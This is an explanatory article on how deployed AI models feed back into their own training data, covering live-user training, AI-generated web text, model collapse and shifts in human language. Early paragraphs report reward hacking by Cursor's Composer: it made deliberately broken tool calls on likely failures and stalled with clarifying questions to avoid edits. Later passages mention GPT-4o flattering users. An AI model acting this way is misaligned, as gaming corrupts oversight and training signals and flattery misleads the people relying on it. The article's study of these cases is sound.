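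Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the new training, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Still, this is the side-by-side comparison that InstructGPT lacked, and OpenAI's account of its own test on GPT-4o gives no such figures. Users reacted differently to different versions of Composer, and Cursor trains on such reactions. Cursor has not published how a later version would have turned out if an older one had supplied the data.

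The cycle also produced two kinds of cheating. The first involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the model has a 20 percent chance of success. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0, which is higher. The broken calls kept Composer's likely failures out of the data that would train its successor. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the average for an honest attempt.

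In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward did not limit them, and without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

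Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live products gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that games the score simply gets a higher score. Real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each attempt to game the reward is in effect reported as a bug.

GPT-4o is a hard case for this argument because its early users were real people, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release the model. A programmer can run code and see it fail, but someone who receives flattering advice may have no comparable test and may enjoy the flattery. Users' reactions after the full release were among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the model, so real use did help expose the problem, but only after the flattery had reached everyone. Even in Cursor's own case of the clarifying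 questions, the company credits its monitoring and does not mention complaints. The argument also holds only if the reward captures what users want, which was in doubt in all three cases.

Checking an agent's work may get harder in programming too. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages, so that users judge a finished result instead of each edit and give rarer but clearer feedback. But the feedback will be clearer only about what users can see, and the simulated travellers could not see that their bookings had failed.

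### Whether chatbots change users' views

In the examples so far, the feedback changed because different models drew different reactions from people whose views may have stayed the same. A chatbot could also change people's views, and so their later ratings. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI can change views. In experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. But these conversations were set up for persuasion, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

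Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

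Because participants were randomly assigned, the small shift is good evidence about the first half of the loop, in which a chatbot changes its users' opinions. It suggests that occasional covert argument will not do much to change the political opinions in a chatbot's future training data. The experiment did not test the second half, because nobody trained a model on what the participants said or rated afterwards. The chatbot also argued against what its users already believed, whereas a flattering model agrees with them, so the experiment does not show whether months of agreement would harden people's views or make them rate disagreement more harshly.

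## Generated text as training data

Model-written text also enters later training data through the public web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining. They estimated that in August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, 21.7 percentage points more than in December 2021. The share rose by 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

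The share was lowest, at 11.6 percent, on the most central domains. These are a few hundred sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, that many other well-connected sites link to. The share was 27.5 percent on the least central domains, which include personal sites and those of small businesses and local organizations. A developer who favours well-connected sites would therefore collect less generated text than the overall figure suggests.

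These estimates depend on software that predicts from a text's style whether a model was involved. Visokay and colleagues ran a classifier called Open Pangram on every page. On pages containing English, they also ran Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. They treated flags on pages from before 2022 as false alarms, since hardly any web text came from models then. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of the older English-only pages and detected about 72.5 percent of machine-written English text in labelled test collections. With those rates, flags on 27 percent of English pages would imply a true share of (0.27 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or 33 percent. In their full correction, they also let the false-alarm rate vary with the kind of page.

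The published range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent may be too narrow. By the study's own estimates, Binoculars was hardly better than chance on web pages, so the result depends mostly on the other detector. In a test using text from models of about 2023, that detector caught only 36 percent of the machine-written text in other languages. The two detectors also tend to miss the same texts, an error that lowers the estimate. The study leaves out very short pages and anything behind a login, including much of social media.

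In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Ardi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure by classifying whole sites. They combined Binoculars scores from 15 pages of each English-language site, which reduced false alarms to 0.12 percent of human-written sites. Machine-generated text dominated 20.9 percent of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0 percent in late 2022. They call this a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models.

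Both studies show that models have changed public text, but not that this text has changed later models. Neither study trained a language model on the pages it counted, and a developer may filter out generated pages before training. The generated text also comes from many companies' models, so a feedback loop through the web would often train one company's model on another's output.

### How far a bias can grow

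Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out an early mathematical model of the whole loop. A developer trains a model on human-labelled examples and deploys it. In each round, people add m new examples that they label themselves and k examples that the current model labels, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. Bias here means any average property of the outputs, such as the share of sentences that are toxic. The calibration error δ is the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, then however many rounds follow,

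growth in bias ≤ ((m + k)/m) × δ

To see where the limit comes from, suppose the dataset has settled and contains an excess bias of b. The human examples have no excess bias, and the model's examples have at most b + δ. Since the model labels a share k/(m + k) of the new data, b is at most k/(m + k) × (b + δ). Solving for b gives a maximum of kδ/m. A model trained on that dataset can add another δ, so its excess bias is at most (m + k)δ/m. This limit is 5δ if the model labels 80 percent of new examples and 2δ if it labels 50 percent.

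The size of δ depends partly on how the model chooses its outputs. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a dataset of photographs of female healthcare workers that labels two-thirds of them nurses, though nothing in the photographs shows whether each person is a doctor or a nurse. A model that always picks the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". A model that samples, picking each label at random with its learned probability, will label two-thirds of them "nurse", as in the dataset.

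Suppose the dataset has 300 photographs, 200 of them labelled as nurses, and the next round adds 120 labelled by the model and 30 labelled correctly by people. If the model always picks the most likely label, the nurses' share rises from 67 to 76 percent, and further rounds in the same proportions push it toward 93 percent. Sampling the labels instead keeps the share at 67 percent. However, picking the most likely label is right two-thirds of the time and sampling only five-ninths of the time, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would choose the most likely label even though this distorts the data.

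Taori and Hashimoto found a similar distortion in the labels for real photographs of activities that their dataset associated with women. People had labelled 70 percent of the subjects female, but the first model labelled 90 percent female. After 16 rounds with 80 percent model-labelled data, the figure was 97 percent. The limit is useless here because, with δ at 20 points, it allows the share to reach 170 percent.

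In their language experiment, Taori and Hashimoto used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to complete sentences taken from web pages. They started with 20,000 human-written examples and added 5,000 per round, of which GPT-2 completed 4,000. One version used nucleus sampling, which draws each next word at random from the most likely candidates. The other used beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation as a whole. They counted quotation marks because repetitive outputs tended to contain many of them. Over 13 rounds, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

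The increase under beam search exceeded the theoretical limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, and later models were not guaranteed to stay within that estimate. Training GPT-2 until it had nearly memorized its examples reduced the final count to 0.8 but made it far worse at predicting new text. Feedback did not increase the share of toxic completions, which stayed at 14.5 percent with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5 percent with beam search.

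This experiment contains a full loop, but only the completions could change. Taori and Hashimoto drew every round's prompts, and all the new human text, from the original collection. A deployed chatbot can also change what people ask and how they write.

### The dispute over model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a process in which generated data pollute the training sets of later models. The models first lose rare cases and eventually produce output that barely resembles the original data. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text worse, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept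 a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation's training set, the models deteriorated only slightly.

Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, the less stable method in the GPT-2 experiment, so part of the damage may come from that choice. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected to replacing the old data in each generation, because new web pages do not usually erase old ones. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories and compared replacing the old stories with adding to them. Prediction error rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. The larger dataset does not fully explain the difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the old stories with a new set as large as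 the accumulated one.

They also proved a version of this result for linear models, where each generation fits a line to noisy data that the previous one produced. If data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the error after ten generations is ten times the error after one. If data accumulate, the batch from generation i is only 1/i of the pool, so it adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The total never exceeds 1.65 times the error after one generation, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65.

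The evidence from experiments with accumulating data also has limits. The language experiment contained no human text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories used as the original data. In a similar test with photographs of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, which shares two authors with the accumulation study, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 publications. In one case, an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. Researchers who counted any increase in error as collapse said it had occurred, while those who required error to grow without limit said it had not. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that completely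 replacing real data is unrealistic, but consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

Later theory supports neither side fully. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models trained repeatedly on accumulating data stay accurate under standard assumptions if each round has enough data. It also constructs cases where ordinary training on real data works well but accumulation leads to rapid collapse. In simulations in *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), later models could be more accurate than the first when datasets grew fast enough, even though the share of real data shrank quickly.

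Developers also generate training text on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a mixture of about 30 percent high-quality rephrased text and 70 percent Common Crawl pages generally worked best in its pretraining tests. The researchers controlled what the model rewrote and how much of the output they used, so the result does not show that a similar share of whatever generated text people happen to post would help.

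### How fast human text corrects a model

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt applies his result about stable signals to language models, with human text as the signal. Let P\* be the probabilities of the next word in human text and P the current model's probabilities. If each round's training data consist of a share λ of text from the current model and a share 1 − λ of new human text, then

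P(next) − P\* = λ × (P − P\*)

With 80 percent generated text, each round keeps 80 percent of the error, so after ten rounds 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, of the initial error remains. The error still shrinks toward zero if the human share does too, as long as the share falls slowly enough, for example from 1/2 in the first round to 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. If the share falls faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never drops below half its initial value.

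Correction is much slower if the developer keeps all the old data, because errors from early rounds stay in the pool. If the initial pool is as large as each later addition, and 80 percent of every addition is generated, about 66 percent of the initial error remains after ten rounds and 11 percent remains after about 100,000.

This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that keeping old data helps. The results differ because Hardt's equations assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so they describe how an existing error fades and leave out new errors. According to the equations, a model trained only on its own output (λ = 1) never changes, but such models got worse in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues.

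Training on generated text can eliminate rare phrases through finite-sample error, the chance difference between a sample and its source. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences a model generates. A sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of not containing it. A model that perfectly fits a sample without the phrase will never produce it, and later models trained only on that model's output cannot recover it. New human text can restore the phrase. Keeping old data protects against new sampling errors but slows the correction of old ones.

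### Whether human text stays the same

Hardt's equations and the GPT-2 experiment both assume that people keep writing as they did before, but there is some evidence that they do not. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examines podcasts and 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. For the talks, it compares the frequency of "delve", a word that ChatGPT favours, with a synthetic control, which estimates what the frequency would have been without ChatGPT. It finds an increase after ChatGPT's release, and a significant upward change for "comprehend", "boast" and "swift". Speakers may have picked up these words from the chatbot, but some may have been reading scripts that it wrote. The podcasts are better evidence of changed habits because their speech is more spontaneous.

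Model vocabulary could become more common on a site because new people arrive. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) therefore separately analyzes 9,573 people who answered questions on this network of sites both before and after ChatGPT's release. Their use of typical model vocabulary rose more on sites with more code, and this difference was about 60 percent as large as the estimate for all authors. It was statistically significant for only one measure, the share of answers with at least one such word. The data exclude deleted answers, but the pattern of deletions was the opposite of what would explain the rise. The words alone cannot show whether these people had changed how they write or were pasting in ChatGPT's answers.

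ChatGPT may also have reduced how much people post. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the programming site Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT's release should have affected less. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent within six months. The comparison helps rule out a general decline in question sites, but not events that affected only Stack Overflow.

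The mix of questions changed as well. According to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), basic questions fell from 33 percent of the total on Stack Overflow before the release of generative AI to 6.7 percent three years later. Intermediate questions fell from 53 to 35 percent, so advanced ones rose from about 13 to 58 percent. People may now take easy questions to chatbots. But these figures compare one site with its own past, so changes in moderation or in who uses the site could also have contributed.

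The decline did not occur everywhere. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares information-seeking communities with control communities over six months. It estimates a rise of about 5 percent, with a margin of error that excludes any fall larger than 3.4 percent. Programming questions may have been unusually easy for a chatbot to take over.

These changes affect Hardt's result differently. A shift from basic to advanced questions changes how often each context occurs, which his equations allow as long as no context disappears. If people adopt a model's phrasing, however, P\* changes. Suppose that new human text is always 90 percent original style and 10 percent the current model's style. With 80 percent generated data, each round then keeps 82 percent of the error instead of 80, and about 14 percent remains after ten rounds instead of 11. This imitation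 only slows the correction, but if people permanently keep the phrases they pick up, later models will converge on the new style, and new human text will no longer contain the old one.

### OpenAI's goblins

A quirk of OpenAI's models shows how generated text can carry a habit from one stage of training to the next. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", a playful personality users could select. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

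In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same tasks without those words. Although the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when that personality was not in use. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning spread the habit beyond the personality, and the company then strengthened it by reusing some of the model's outputs in supervised fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

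This loop is not an interventional effect in the strict sense, because the model wrote the reused outputs during training and they did not have to pass through users or the public web. OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase came from reusing outputs. That would require training a second model without the reused outputs, since reinforcement learning could have spread the habit by itself.

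OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. A search for particular words can find a habit like this one, but it would less easily find a change in tone or opinion. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.
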